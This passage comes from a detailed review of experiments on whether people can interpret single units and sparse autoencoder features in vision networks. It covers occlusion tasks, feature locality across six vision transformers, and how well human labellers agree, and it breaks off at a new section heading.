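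People who recognize a minimal patch also agree considerably on its contents. They consistently labeled an average of eight parts per patch. When different people marked where these parts were, their marks had an average overlap of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure includes only the consistently labeled parts, so it probably overstates how well people would agree on everything in the patch.

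Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues found the same kind of drop in videos in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026). They cropped 36 short first-person kitchen videos in up to seven steps and asked 4,360 people to describe the action in at most three words. Recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action, from the minimal crops to the slightly smaller ones. These figures compare average accuracies and do not pick out the worst crop, so they are a more cautious estimate than the 57 points for photographs. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that people rely on a few critical cues, especially the contact between hands and objects.

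### From cropped patches to whole photographs

The patch experiments show that a detail of a few pixels can decide whether most people recognize something. Ullman and colleagues also conclude that different observers have similar visual representations, because recognition breaks down at the same images regardless of individual experience. If this holds for reference images, a detail too coarse to recognize would affect most viewers, not just inattentive ones. They would then have to guess in a forced-choice task, and both accuracy and agreement would fall toward 50%.

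But people who interpret units see whole photographs, which makes a large difference. Ullman and colleagues note that a full image contains so much redundant information that losing the same features would have little effect. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how much the surroundings help. Participants saw a box marking where an object would appear, then the picture for a fifth of a second, and then typed a word for the object. When the picture showed only the object, they named 14% of the smallest objects, which were 16 to 32 pixels across in an image of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, and 67% of the largest, which were 224 to 288 pixels across. Showing the whole scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest, to about 66% and 74%, which removed most of the disadvantage of small objects.

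The smallest objects in Zhang and colleagues' study covered about one degree of the visual field, slightly more than the 0.7 degrees of a 30-pixel eye in Borowski and colleagues' laboratory. Participants there had unlimited time and nine strong references to compare, so it seems unlikely that many of them failed to recognize an eye, unless the photograph was too coarse. But Zhang and colleagues told people where to look, while the viewer of a reference image has to find the decisive feature among everything else in the picture.

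The tasks also differ. In the patch experiments, people name an object, and the surroundings help by making some names more likely than others. To predict a unit's response, people have to work out which part of the picture matters, and the surroundings add wrong candidates, as the beaks and claws did in the feather example. People could therefore see a small decisive feature clearly and still misinterpret the unit. The patch experiments remove most of the surroundings, so they neither support nor rule out this difficulty.

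The details that matter to a network may differ from those that matter to people. Ullman and colleagues had used human viewers to find their image patches. When the patches were reduced slightly, recognition fell by 71 points for people but only 14 for computer vision programs. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) suspected that this difference came from how the patches were selected. They repeated the search with a network in place of the human viewers, and at the network's own recognition threshold, its probability for the correct answer fell by 99 points. Networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so this drop looks steeper than a drop in the share of people who recognize a patch, but the network was clearly sensitive to small losses.

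Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same fragility in several networks. In many cases a network classified one region of a photograph correctly and another incorrectly, although the two differed by a single row or column of pixels. These regions were often larger than the average minimal patch for people. Funke and colleagues note that people do poorly on patches that a network has selected, and conclude that people and machines depend on different minimal features. All of these tests concern whole networks that name objects, not single units. If single units also differ from people in this way, some will respond to details that a viewer sees clearly but has no reason to consider important.

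## Can people tell which part of an image drives a unit?

People who understand what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how its response changes when that part of the image is covered. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. The workers were right on about 67% of trials with reference images and 60% without them.

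### The occlusion task

The researchers reused 18 of the units that Borowski and colleagues had drawn at random from Inception V1. The 18 units included one from the branch with filters 3 positions wide and one from the pooling branch in each of the nine modules. The query photographs for each unit were those that activated it most strongly among 599,552 ImageNet images.

Each square measured 90 by 90 pixels, or 16% of the image's area, and was filled with the average color of the pixels it covered. A computer tried every position. The copy with the highest remaining activation was the correct answer, and the copy with the lowest was the wrong one. The uncovered photograph stayed visible above the two copies, so participants could see what each square hid.

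The reference images next to them were all strongly activating. Participants therefore couldn't rule out a query image by matching it to weak references, as some had done in the earlier task. There were five conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations
- **Natural:** the photographs that ranked just below the query images
- **Mixed:** five photographs and four feature visualizations
- **Blurred:** the natural references, with everything blurred except one 90-pixel square
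- **None:** no reference images

Each condition had 50 workers, and each worker took part in only one condition. The researchers built ten image sets, each with one query pair per unit, and gave each set to five workers per condition. Each unit therefore received 50 answers per condition, compared with ten in the laboratory study.

Workers practiced on easy trials in blocks of four until they got a whole block right. They then answered 18 main trials without feedback, mixed with three obvious catch trials. The researchers excluded and replaced anyone who needed more than five attempts to pass the practice, failed two catch trials, always chose the same side, read the instructions in under 20 seconds, or took less than 90 seconds or more than 15 minutes overall. The time limits were looser in the condition without references.

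Covering part of a photograph could make it so odd that the network's response means little. To check for this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely categories before and after covering, and found an overlap for 97.8% of the images. This test is lenient because it concerns the network's final output, not the unit.

### Accuracy with and without reference images

The two first authors also answered all ten image sets in every condition.

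| Reference images | Accuracy, workers | Accuracy, two authors | Workers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

The margins of error (two standard errors) are 3 to 5 percentage points either way. Among the workers, only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. If people either know the answer or guess, 60% accuracy means they knew it on 20% of trials, and 67% means they knew it on 34%. On that assumption, reference images of any kind supplied the answer on about one trial in seven.

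Carelessness among the workers probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the authors, who designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The comparison is imperfect, though. The authors saw the same query images in every condition, always starting without references and ending with blurred ones, so familiarity may have helped them in the later conditions. Workers also did well with natural images in an easier task. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the laboratory experiment online with 260 people, accuracy was 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones.

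Fel and colleagues later ran the occlusion task with 174 people and three networks. People did not do significantly better with feature visualizations made by Olah and colleagues' method than with no reference images, but they did with images from Fel and colleagues' own method. The experiment used output-layer units, each of which stands for an image category. These units are poorly suited to finding small decisive features, because the evidence for a category is often a whole object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, questions whether testing single neurons is advisable and suggests testing meaningful directions in the network's activations instead. Another method for generating images, *VITAL* (2025), performed best in a user study with a similar protocol.

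### Blurred references

The blurred references should have been the most useful. For each image, a computer had found the square that kept the unit's activation highest when left sharp, so the sharp area showed the region that mattered. The blur hid details but left a general impression of the scene.

Workers spent more time on these trials than on any others, but their accuracy was 66%. The margins of error are consistent with a gain of a few points over ordinary photographs, but not with a large one.

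If people misread units mainly because they can't find the relevant region among everything else in a photograph, marking the region should help. It didn't, which is some evidence against the claim about small features. But the sharp square is still large enough that an eye 30 pixels wide fills only one ninth of it, and the rest may show a nose, a forehead and fur. The blurred references narrow the search but don't show which of the things inside the square causes the response.

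The sharp square may also give participants slightly different information from what they need. It shows which region is enough to keep the activation high when the surroundings are blurred, but participants have to judge which region lowers the activation most when hidden. For a unit that responds to dog fur, any furry square might be enough, and hiding one would lower the activation only slightly because the others remain.

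### What simple rules achieve

Participants without references knew nothing about the unit and still scored 60%, so something in the query images must have helped them. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well four simple rules would do at choosing between the two copies based on what the square in each copy hides, without any information about the unit.

| Rule | Choose the copy whose square ... | Accuracy | Kappa with participants |
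|---|---|---|---|
| Center | is farther from the middle | 49% | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Object | hides less of the most prominent object | 63% | not calculated |
| Variance | hides the more uniform area | 63% | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Saliency | hides the area people are less likely to look at | 61% | 0.27 to 0.40 |

For the object rule, three authors judged all 180 image pairs by eye. The rule gave no clear answer on 58 pairs, often because the photograph had no single main object. Because of these unclear cases, which the researchers counted as coin flips, they calculated no kappa for the rule. With the three authors' majority vote instead of their average score, the rule reached 70%, more than the average worker with reference images. The saliency rule uses DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture.

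These rules probably work because the researchers chose photographs from among those that activate the unit most strongly. The network learned to name objects, so the unit often responds to the main object in these photographs. A participant who always keeps that object visible will do fairly well without learning anything about the unit. With reference images, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with the best of these rules.

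### How much participants agreed

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of people with the same image set and averaged the results. The last column below gives the kappa expected at the measured accuracy if people answered independently and all trials were equally hard.

| Reference images | Kappa with people in the same condition | Kappa with people without references | Kappa with the saliency rule | Expected from accuracy alone |
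|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Natural | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Blurred | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Agreement between people never exceeds 0.33. The highest measured value, 0.40, is the agreement between people given natural references and the saliency rule. The margins on the measured values are mostly 0.03 to 0.07.

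In the condition without references, kappa is 0.28, but accuracy alone would produce only 0.04. If the two answers were about equally common, a kappa of 0.28 means that two people gave the same answer on 64% of trials. Both were right on about 42% and both wrong on about 22%, compared with the 36% and 16% expected if they had answered independently. These people had no information about the unit, so their agreement can only come from a shared habit in how they responded to the photographs and squares. This habit led them to the same wrong answers as well as the same right ones.

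That habit may well be looking at the prominent part of the picture, but this doesn't explain all of the agreement. Suppose each person follows the saliency rule on the same share of trials and guesses on the rest. Kappa between a person and the rule is then that share, and kappa between two people is the share squared. For natural references, this gives 0.40² = 0.16, about half of the measured 0.33. Without references, it gives 0.10, compared with a measured 0.28. The rest must come from something else people share, such as recognizing the same main object where the saliency model predicts attention elsewhere. With natural references, people could also share an interpretation of the unit. A preference for the center of the image plays no visible role.

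Synthetic references raised accuracy by 7 points over no references but halved agreement, to about the level expected from accuracy alone. People with natural references agreed much more than people with synthetic ones and were no more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use more consistent information from natural images because they are more familiar with them. The synthetic images may also have made people abandon the habit they would otherwise have followed, without giving them a common interpretation to replace it.

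### Differences between units, photographs and occlusions

Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the type of reference. It was close to the average or just above 50% for most units, with a few exceptions. One of the easiest units, from the pooling branch of the eighth module, seems to respond to a yellow and black pattern that is clearly visible in its references and query images. Only one unit, from the pooling branch of the second module, had accuracy clearly below 50%, and neither its references nor its query images make clear what it responds to.

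For a few units, reference images seemed to raise accuracy by about 20 points, but sampling noise could explain much of that gain. With 50 answers per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 10 points for a single unit. If references improved accuracy by 7 points for every unit, roughly one comparison in eleven would still show a gain of 20 points or more.

Accuracy also varied between the ten image sets for the same unit. This is partly because only five people judged each pair, but a unit's query photographs can also look very different from each other. A person may predict the unit's response correctly in one photograph and incorrectly in the next without changing their interpretation of the unit.

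The unit with the eyes, from the pooling branch of the third module, was among the 18. Zimmermann and colleagues use it as their example of a difficult unit when they break accuracy down by image set. It had received ordinary scores in the laboratory, so this is the first measured sign that people struggle with it. But it is only one unit, and it could be difficult for reasons other than the size of an eye.

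The researchers expected trials to be easier when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. They measured this with the relative activation difference:

d = (a_high − a_low) / a_full

Here a_full is the activation for the uncovered photograph, and a_high and a_low are the activations for the two covered copies. Accuracy tended to rise with d. The rank correlation between accuracy and d, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was between 0.43 and 0.60 in the pooling branch, depending on the condition, and at most about 0.24 in the other branch.

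In the pooling branch the correlation was 0.43 even without references, so people who knew nothing about the unit also did better when d was large. Doing better at large d therefore doesn't only reflect understanding of the unit. A plausible reason is that d is large when one square hides the main object and the other hides background, and in those cases keeping the main object visible gives the right answer.

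### An eye or the face around it

The study did not vary or measure the size of the decisive feature, so its results can't directly show whether small features are harder to identify. The fixed square also makes the task a poor test of this question.

Suppose a unit responds to eyes and the photograph shows a dog. The square that lowers the activation most covers the eyes and probably much of the face. The other square covers some grass. People will choose the copy with the covered grass whether they think the unit responds to eyes, faces, noses or dogs. All of them are marked right, and their answers agree perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely the squares can cover the part that drives the unit.

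A simplified calculation shows which feature sizes the task can distinguish. It assumes that the decisive feature is a square in the middle of a 224-pixel image, and that the unit's activation is proportional to how much of the feature is visible and depends on nothing else.

| Side of the feature | Share of the image | Hidden by the most harmful square | Hidden by the least harmful square | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
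| 30 pixels | 2% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 90 pixels | 16% | 100% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 65% | 9% | 0.55 |
| 168 pixels | 56% | 29% | 14% | 0.15 |
| 224 pixels | 100% | 16% | 16% | 0 |

Feature size makes almost no difference to d below 90 pixels. Above that, d falls quickly, because no square can completely hide or avoid a large feature. Real units are more complicated, since their receptive fields are wide and a photograph may contain several copies of the feature. But if the calculation is roughly right, features spread over much of the image produce the smallest differences, and accuracy was lower when the differences were small. Small features may well make this task easier, though that would not make them easier to interpret, because participants can benefit from a large d without identifying the feature.

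### A design that varies feature size

To test the claim about small features, researchers would have to measure each feature's size before anyone sees the images. They could cover parts of each photograph with squares from perhaps 15 to 150 pixels wide and record the width of the smallest square that halves the unit's activation. Measuring the area where the unit responds strongly would be less reliable. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a feature for "despair" whose strongest response was at a patch of background. Repeating the measurement with something other than colored squares, such as blur, would show whether the result depends on how the image is covered.

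The squares would then have to match the feature. For a unit that responds to eyes, one 30-pixel square could cover an eye and the other the dog's nose. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs would have no reason to prefer either copy. The researchers could also choose pairs in which both squares hide equally prominent areas, so that the saliency rule scores 50%. They could keep the values of d similar for small and large features, because otherwise a difference in accuracy could come from d instead of size. Small squares would need a visible outline, because a patch of average color can be hard to see on plain fur.

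Several people should see each image pair with references and several others without, so that researchers can subtract the effect of people's habits. Some participants could also see the photographs enlarged, to test whether the problem is that people can't see the feature. If people see the eye and still think the nose matters, enlargement won't help, and they will agree with each other while scoring below 50%.

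The number of units matters as much as the number of people. Suppose a study collects 50 answers per unit with references and 50 without, and the true gain from references varies between units with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess. It would then need about 60 units and 6,000 answers to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in gain between the smaller and the larger half of the features. That is feasible, since workers in the occlusion experiment gave 4,500 answers to main trials. With 18 units, only a difference of about 18 points would show up reliably. The average gain from reference images was 7 points, so even if small features had gained nothing and large ones 14 points, the original experiment would probably have missed the difference.

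## Are features confined to a small area harder to locate and describe?

None of the experiments described so far measured the size of a decisive feature. Colin and colleagues came closer in 2026 by calculating how concentrated the features of six networks were in one part of an image. People were better at locating and describing features from networks whose features were more concentrated. This seems to contradict Borowski and colleagues, who had suspected that very small object parts make units hard to interpret.

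### Six networks and two tasks

All six networks are vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned to sort labeled photographs into categories (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with accompanying text.

Single units in such networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Colin and colleagues therefore tested sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations at one patch as a sum:

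e ≈ b + z₁ · d₁ + z₂ · d₂ + … + zₘ · dₘ

Here e is the list of numbers the network computes for the patch (768 numbers in five of the six networks), and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, another list of the same length, and z is how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder learns the directions, and only a few z values can be nonzero at any one patch. A feature in this study is one direction, and its response at a patch is the corresponding z. Each autoencoder had ten times as many directions as e has numbers.

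For each network, the researchers picked the features that contributed most to classifying a set of ImageNet photographs. They also removed features that respond to most images. This left between 545 and 1,305 features per network, almost 5,900 in total. The selection probably favors features that help to identify the main object, so features for incidental small details may be rare.

About 440 people took part online, and the analysis includes roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks. About 4,470 of these responses were descriptions, covering about 300 features per network, with two or three people describing each feature. The rest were clicks, with one or two per feature. The researchers tested many features instead of collecting many answers per feature because a pilot had suggested that this gives a steadier score for a whole network.

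Participants saw a synthetic image and nine exemplars with heatmaps, then either clicked on a new photograph or wrote a description. A method called RISE made the heatmaps. It covers random parts of an image many times and records the feature's response each time. Regions that tend to be visible when the response is strong appear bright.

The click score, explained earlier, is 0.5 for a pixel of average heatmap value and 1 for the brightest pixel. Colin and colleagues take the median over each network's features and multiply it by 100. Plausibility measures how well a description fits crops from the exemplars. Each crop is 96 pixels wide and centered on the brightest point of the heatmap.

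### Scores for each network

| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

Agreement between descriptions ranged from 0.43 for DINOv2 to 0.52. The plausibility scores were almost identical, but they differed more relative to the chance level of 0.19. ViT-S scored 0.084 above chance and SigLIP 0.063, so the difference between them is about a quarter of ViT-S's margin over chance.

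The supervised networks lead on both measures, though ViT-S is only marginally ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on clicks. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC, ViT-S scored 69.2, behind CLIP and DINOv3 at 72.2 and 72.4. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, so the gap between them and the rest is better supported than the gap between supervised networks and foundation models.

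Autoencoders trained from different random starting values can find different features, so the researchers trained a second one for each network. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close counterpart in the second set. Using only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points.

Confidence also predicted click scores poorly, mostly because of DINOv2. The rank correlation between confidence and click score is 0.09 across all six networks and 0.9 without DINOv2. Confidence may well be informative for most networks, but anyone who had used it to choose an interpretable network would have chosen DINOv2, whose features people located worst. One possible reason for people's confidence, which the study did not test, is that DINOv2's exemplars look alike, which makes people feel they have understood the feature even when they have picked up on the wrong similarity.

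### Measuring how concentrated a response is

Colin and colleagues measure locality, the extent to which a response is confined to a small share of the image, with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − L₁ / L₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of cells in the map, L₁ is the sum of the absolute values in all cells, and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if a single cell contains the entire response and 0 if all cells respond equally. When k cells respond equally and the others not at all, L₁ / L₂ is √k. A map with 14 by 14 cells then gives:

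| Cells that respond, out of 196 | L₁ / L₂ | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.54 |
| 196 | 14 | 0 |

The researchers apply the formula to the pixels of the heatmaps rather than to the 196 patches, which changes the values somewhat. For a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels that is black except for one evenly bright square w pixels wide, H is (224 − w) / 223. An eye 30 pixels wide would score 0.87, and a dog's head 90 pixels wide would score 0.60. To get the value for a network, the researchers average over the nine exemplars of each feature and then over all the network's features.

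H depends only on the cells' values, not their positions, so it is the same whether the 49 responding cells form one block or are scattered across the image. A feature that responds to many small dots can therefore have the same locality as one that responds to a single large object.

H is also very sensitive to a faint background. If the pixels around the 30-pixel eye have a fifth of its brightness instead of being black, H drops from 0.87 to 0.10, even though anyone looking at the heatmap would still see one bright spot. RISE heatmaps usually have some background, because every random cover that leaves the eye visible also leaves other parts of the image visible, and those parts get some of the credit. If the background remains in the calculation, a low H can come from a large feature or from a small one in a noisy heatmap.

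Colin and colleagues also measured how well each heatmap compresses as an image file, to capture whether responses are grouped. A map with one contiguous bright region compresses better than one with scattered spots. But a map with a single bright pixel and a uniform map both compress very well, so this measure can't distinguish a tiny feature from one that covers the whole image.

### Networks with more local features scored higher

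Locality correlated strongly with the click score (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement between descriptions (0.82). Networks whose heatmaps compressed to smaller files also tended to score better. The correlations with file size were −0.64 for clicks, −0.52 for plausibility and −0.88 for agreement, but only the correlation with agreement was statistically significant.

The researchers present these figures as rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the networks. With six networks and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 and so on, in steps of about 0.057, and none of the three figures is one of these values. The figures are probably ordinary correlations, which also depend on the distances between the scores. The direction of the result doesn't change, but a single network with extreme values has more influence on an ordinary correlation than on a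 rank correlation.

Six data points give imprecise estimates. The usual approximation for ordinary correlations gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.99 for the click score and 0.03 to 0.98 for agreement. Colin and colleagues also examined other properties of the networks, such as their accuracy on ImageNet and how well they separate objects from each other, and calculated 33 correlations in all between eleven properties and three scores. Seven had p-values below 0.05, whereas one or two probably would by chance.

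Six of those seven concern only two properties, Hoyer sparsity and how well the similarities between images in a network match people's judgments across broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The seventh concerns the compression measure. The correlations for the similarity match were 0.84 to 0.85. The more local networks may also organize images more as people do, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two with six networks. The supervised networks learned the categories of ImageNet, and the test images also came from ImageNet. People may find features that correspond to familiar objects easier to interpret, and those objects also take up less space than whole scenes.

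Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 is more informative, because they belong to the same family and DINOv3's training objective promotes local features. The click score was 8.6 points higher for DINOv3, but plausibility was almost the same (0.260 against 0.259). If the training objective caused this difference, it helped people locate the features but not describe them in a way that fits the exemplars better. The two networks also differ in other ways, including patch size.

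The heatmaps could also explain part of the correlation. RISE heatmaps determine the measured locality, the correct answers for the clicks, and the positions of the crops for plausibility. If RISE works badly for a network, its heatmaps will be blurry, which will lower the measured locality, misdirect participants, and cause some correct clicks to be counted as wrong. Agreement between descriptions depends less on heatmap quality because it compares only the texts, but participants still looked at the heatmaps before writing.

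### Why tiny features could still be difficult

A heatmap marked the decisive feature on all nine exemplars, so participants in this study did not have to search for it, unlike those in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. If small features are hard mainly because people overlook them, heatmaps should remove most of the difficulty. The blurred references in the occlusion task had a similar purpose and didn't help much, but they left a 90-pixel square sharp, and a heatmap can mark a smaller region. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much they helped or whether they helped more for small features.

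Concentrated features also need not be tiny. Colin and colleagues contrast features that respond to an object part or a texture with diffuse ones, which mix local content with the wider scene. This mostly compares medium-sized features with very large ones. On the Hoyer scale, narrowing a feature from a whole scene to a dog's head adds about 0.60, and narrowing it from the head to the eye adds another 0.27. Networks could differ mainly in the first step, while the claim about small features concerns only the second.

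The plausibility scores fit this explanation. For a feature that seems to respond to the eyes of a stingray, the researchers wrote and scored two descriptions, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes". Both scored 0.312 against whole images. Against crops around the brightest point, the general description scored 0.261 and the specific one 0.29. Scores based on crops can therefore be higher for someone who notices the small part. If networks differed mainly in how often people noticed such parts, the differences between networks should shrink when whole images replace the crops, but the gap between the highest and lowest networks was 0.021 with crops and 0.027 with whole images. The networks more likely differed in how often people named the right kind of object at all.

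A crop 96 pixels wide also has the same weakness as the square in the occlusion task. The label "dog's face" may fit it as well as "dog's eye" does, even if the network responds only to the eye.

A feature may also respond in a smaller area than the one it depends on. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a feature of CLIP's transformer called "roaring face", which needs eyes and a nose together with the open mouth. Someone who looked only at the strongest response could describe the feature as an open mouth, and would then expect it in pictures that lack the eyes and nose. RISE heatmaps avoid part of this problem because they show how covering a region changes the response. But a feature that depends on several parts together can still produce one bright spot if one part matters more than the others.

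Diffuse features are at a disadvantage in the click task even when participants understand them. For example, a feature that responds to underwater scenes might have a heatmap that is bright almost everywhere. A participant who understands the feature still has to click somewhere, and the score depends on small differences between nearly equal pixels, so it stays near what a random click would get. This would make even well-understood diffuse features look hard to interpret. It cannot explain the correlations with the two description scores, which don't involve choosing a location.

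### Comparing networks is not the same as comparing features

If features confined to a small area are harder to locate and describe, people should do worse on a unit that responds to an eye than on one that responds to a head. Colin and colleagues instead compared whole networks, using each network's average locality and typical score. They publish examples of features that people located well but described badly, and the reverse, but no correlation between individual features' locality and scores. The additional locality results in their appendix are also averages over each network.

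Averages can show the opposite trend from individual features. In the invented example below, people find tiny features harder than medium-sized ones in both networks.

| Type of feature | Click score | Share in network A | Share in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, such as an eye | 70 | 20% | 10% |
| Medium, such as a head | 85 | 80% | 40% |
| Spread over the scene | 60 | 0% | 50% |
| **Average click score** | | **82** | **71** |

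In a hypothetical case, network A has twice as many tiny features as network B, its features are more local on average, and it scores 11 points higher. Borowski and colleagues could still be right about tiny features in both networks, but comparing the averages would suggest the opposite. The actual results may not look like this, but we can't rule it out from six network averages.

The existing data should be enough to check this. Each of the almost 5,900 features has nine heatmaps and usually at least one click. One click is a noisy measure of how well people understand a feature, which would weaken any correlation with feature size, but within a network of 1,000 features even a correlation of 0.1 would be distinguishable from chance. To test the suspicion about eyes, researchers would have to look for a curve, because performance could improve as features shrink from scenes to heads and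 then get worse as they shrink further, a pattern that a single correlation coefficient could miss.

A feature-level analysis would also have to correct for the click score, which is stricter on concentrated features, as explained earlier for random clicks. Suppose a heatmap has one spot that fades smoothly, with brightness 10 pixels from the center at about 60% of the peak. A click 20 pixels from the center scores 0.77. If the spot is three times as wide, the same click scores 0.95. A participant who understands both features equally well and misses by the same distance therefore gets a lower score on the smaller one. Without a correction, small features could appear harder to locate only because the scoring is stricter. The networks with local features did better despite this, so strict scoring can't explain the published correlation.

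The results are fairly good evidence that people struggle with features that respond to large parts of an image, at least when they see heatmaps. For features as small as an eye, the results show only that they are not hard enough for people to lower the scores of the networks with the most local features, and those networks may have few features that small.

### Do people name the same thing?

Several studies before 2026 compared the names people gave to what a network detects. Their agreement figures look very different, mostly because they measured agreement on different scales and at different stages of the task.

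One stage of interpreting a unit is deciding whether there is anything to name. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed people panels of 100 synthetic images, each panel made for one unit of AlexNet. Five or six people judged each of the 3,299 panels, saying whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, naming it. Images that shared only similar colors, shapes or textures counted as a "no".

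In the last convolutional layer, 22% of the answers were "yes", and at least 80% of people said "yes" for only 4.3% of the units, or about 11 of 256. If the answers were unrelated, about 1% of units would reach this level by chance. In the output layer, where each unit stands for one category, the share was 59%. Under these instructions, people should have answered "no" for a unit that responds to fur or curved lines, so the low share for hidden layers doesn't mean that people could make no sense of the remaining units.

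People agreed more readily when heatmaps marked what to look at. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019) studied a network that recognizes bird species. For each of 12 species, a small additional network reduced 4,096 units to five features. Five annotators saw the test photographs with a total of about 1,500 heatmaps of the features that mattered most for the decision. They sorted the heatmaps into groups, such as "wing" or "eye", and could leave out any they found unclear.

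For most species, the annotators left out roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps, often because a heatmap highlighted the edge of the image or some background. They largely agreed on which ones to leave out. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the heatmaps that at least one of them had named.

The second stage is whether people group and name things alike. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched two annotators' groups by how many heatmaps the groups shared, regardless of their names. In their example, one person's "wing" group matches another's "open wing", and "beak" matches "nose". When each group could match only one other group, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into matching groups. When a group could match several others, as when one person split "head" into smaller parts, 91% did.

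For the black-capped vireo, a small songbird, "eye" was the entire explanation for more than 88% of the network's predictions. Annotators agreed more on this species than on average, at 86% under the strict rule, so they evidently had little trouble with this small feature when a heatmap pointed to it. However, the agreement measure has no correction for chance. If two people each put 80% of the heatmaps into one group, at least 64% would match on average even if they sorted at random. A species whose heatmaps nearly all show eyes will therefore tend to produce high agreement.

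People agree much less in the words they use than in the groups they form. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images per unit, with the regions of strongest response highlighted, and summarized in one sentence what those regions showed. They typically spent about 30 seconds on each unit.

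Agreement between workers, measured with BERTScore, averaged between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. BERTScore matches the words of two sentences by similarity of meaning, so synonyms count as partial matches. The low values suggest that the score was rescaled, as is common, so that unrelated sentences get about 0 and identical ones get 1. On that scale, agreement was poor but clearly better than chance. These values can't be compared with the 0.43 to 0.52 in Colin and colleagues' study, which used a different similarity measure and didn't set unrelated sentences to zero.

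People shown the same highlighted regions can still disagree about how general a description should be. Three people described one unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", all of which could fit the same regions. The first person listed what was there, the second stated what it had in common, and the third named one striking case. Only the second description would lead someone to expect a response to a garden hose. The three descriptions of another unit were nearly the same: "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". Hernandez and colleagues didn't compare agreement with the size of the highlighted regions, although their data would allow it.

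High agreement on a name also doesn't mean that the name fits the network. Gale and colleagues compared names only for units where at least 80% of people had seen an object. In the last convolutional layer, people's names matched each other about 90% of the time, but they matched the object in the photograph that activated the unit most only 34% of the time. The 34% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few units (the standard error is 14 points), and a single photograph is a crude standard. In the output layer, the match was 95%, so the method works when a unit does stand for an object.

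A more recent study suggests that even people who choose the same name for a feature may expect different responses from it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two sparse autoencoder features and then predict, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly each would respond to new images. Most people correctly described the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions varied much more. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31 between people.

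Six of the 20 test images produced no response, and seven of the 16 people recognized all or nearly all of these. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. With two features and 16 people, this is only a hint, but it would explain why a shared one-word label is a weak sign of shared understanding. "Water" could mean that a feature responds to any wet surface or only to ripples, and people who interpret the label differently will disagree about a calm lake.

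## What happens when the reference images point to different features?

The people who wrote "branches" and "water" had reference images that clearly showed branches and water. But for many units, the nine images seem to have nothing in common. A person then has to decide whether the images share something hard to name or the unit responds to unrelated things, and two people can easily decide differently.

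### Three ways in which evidence can be mixed

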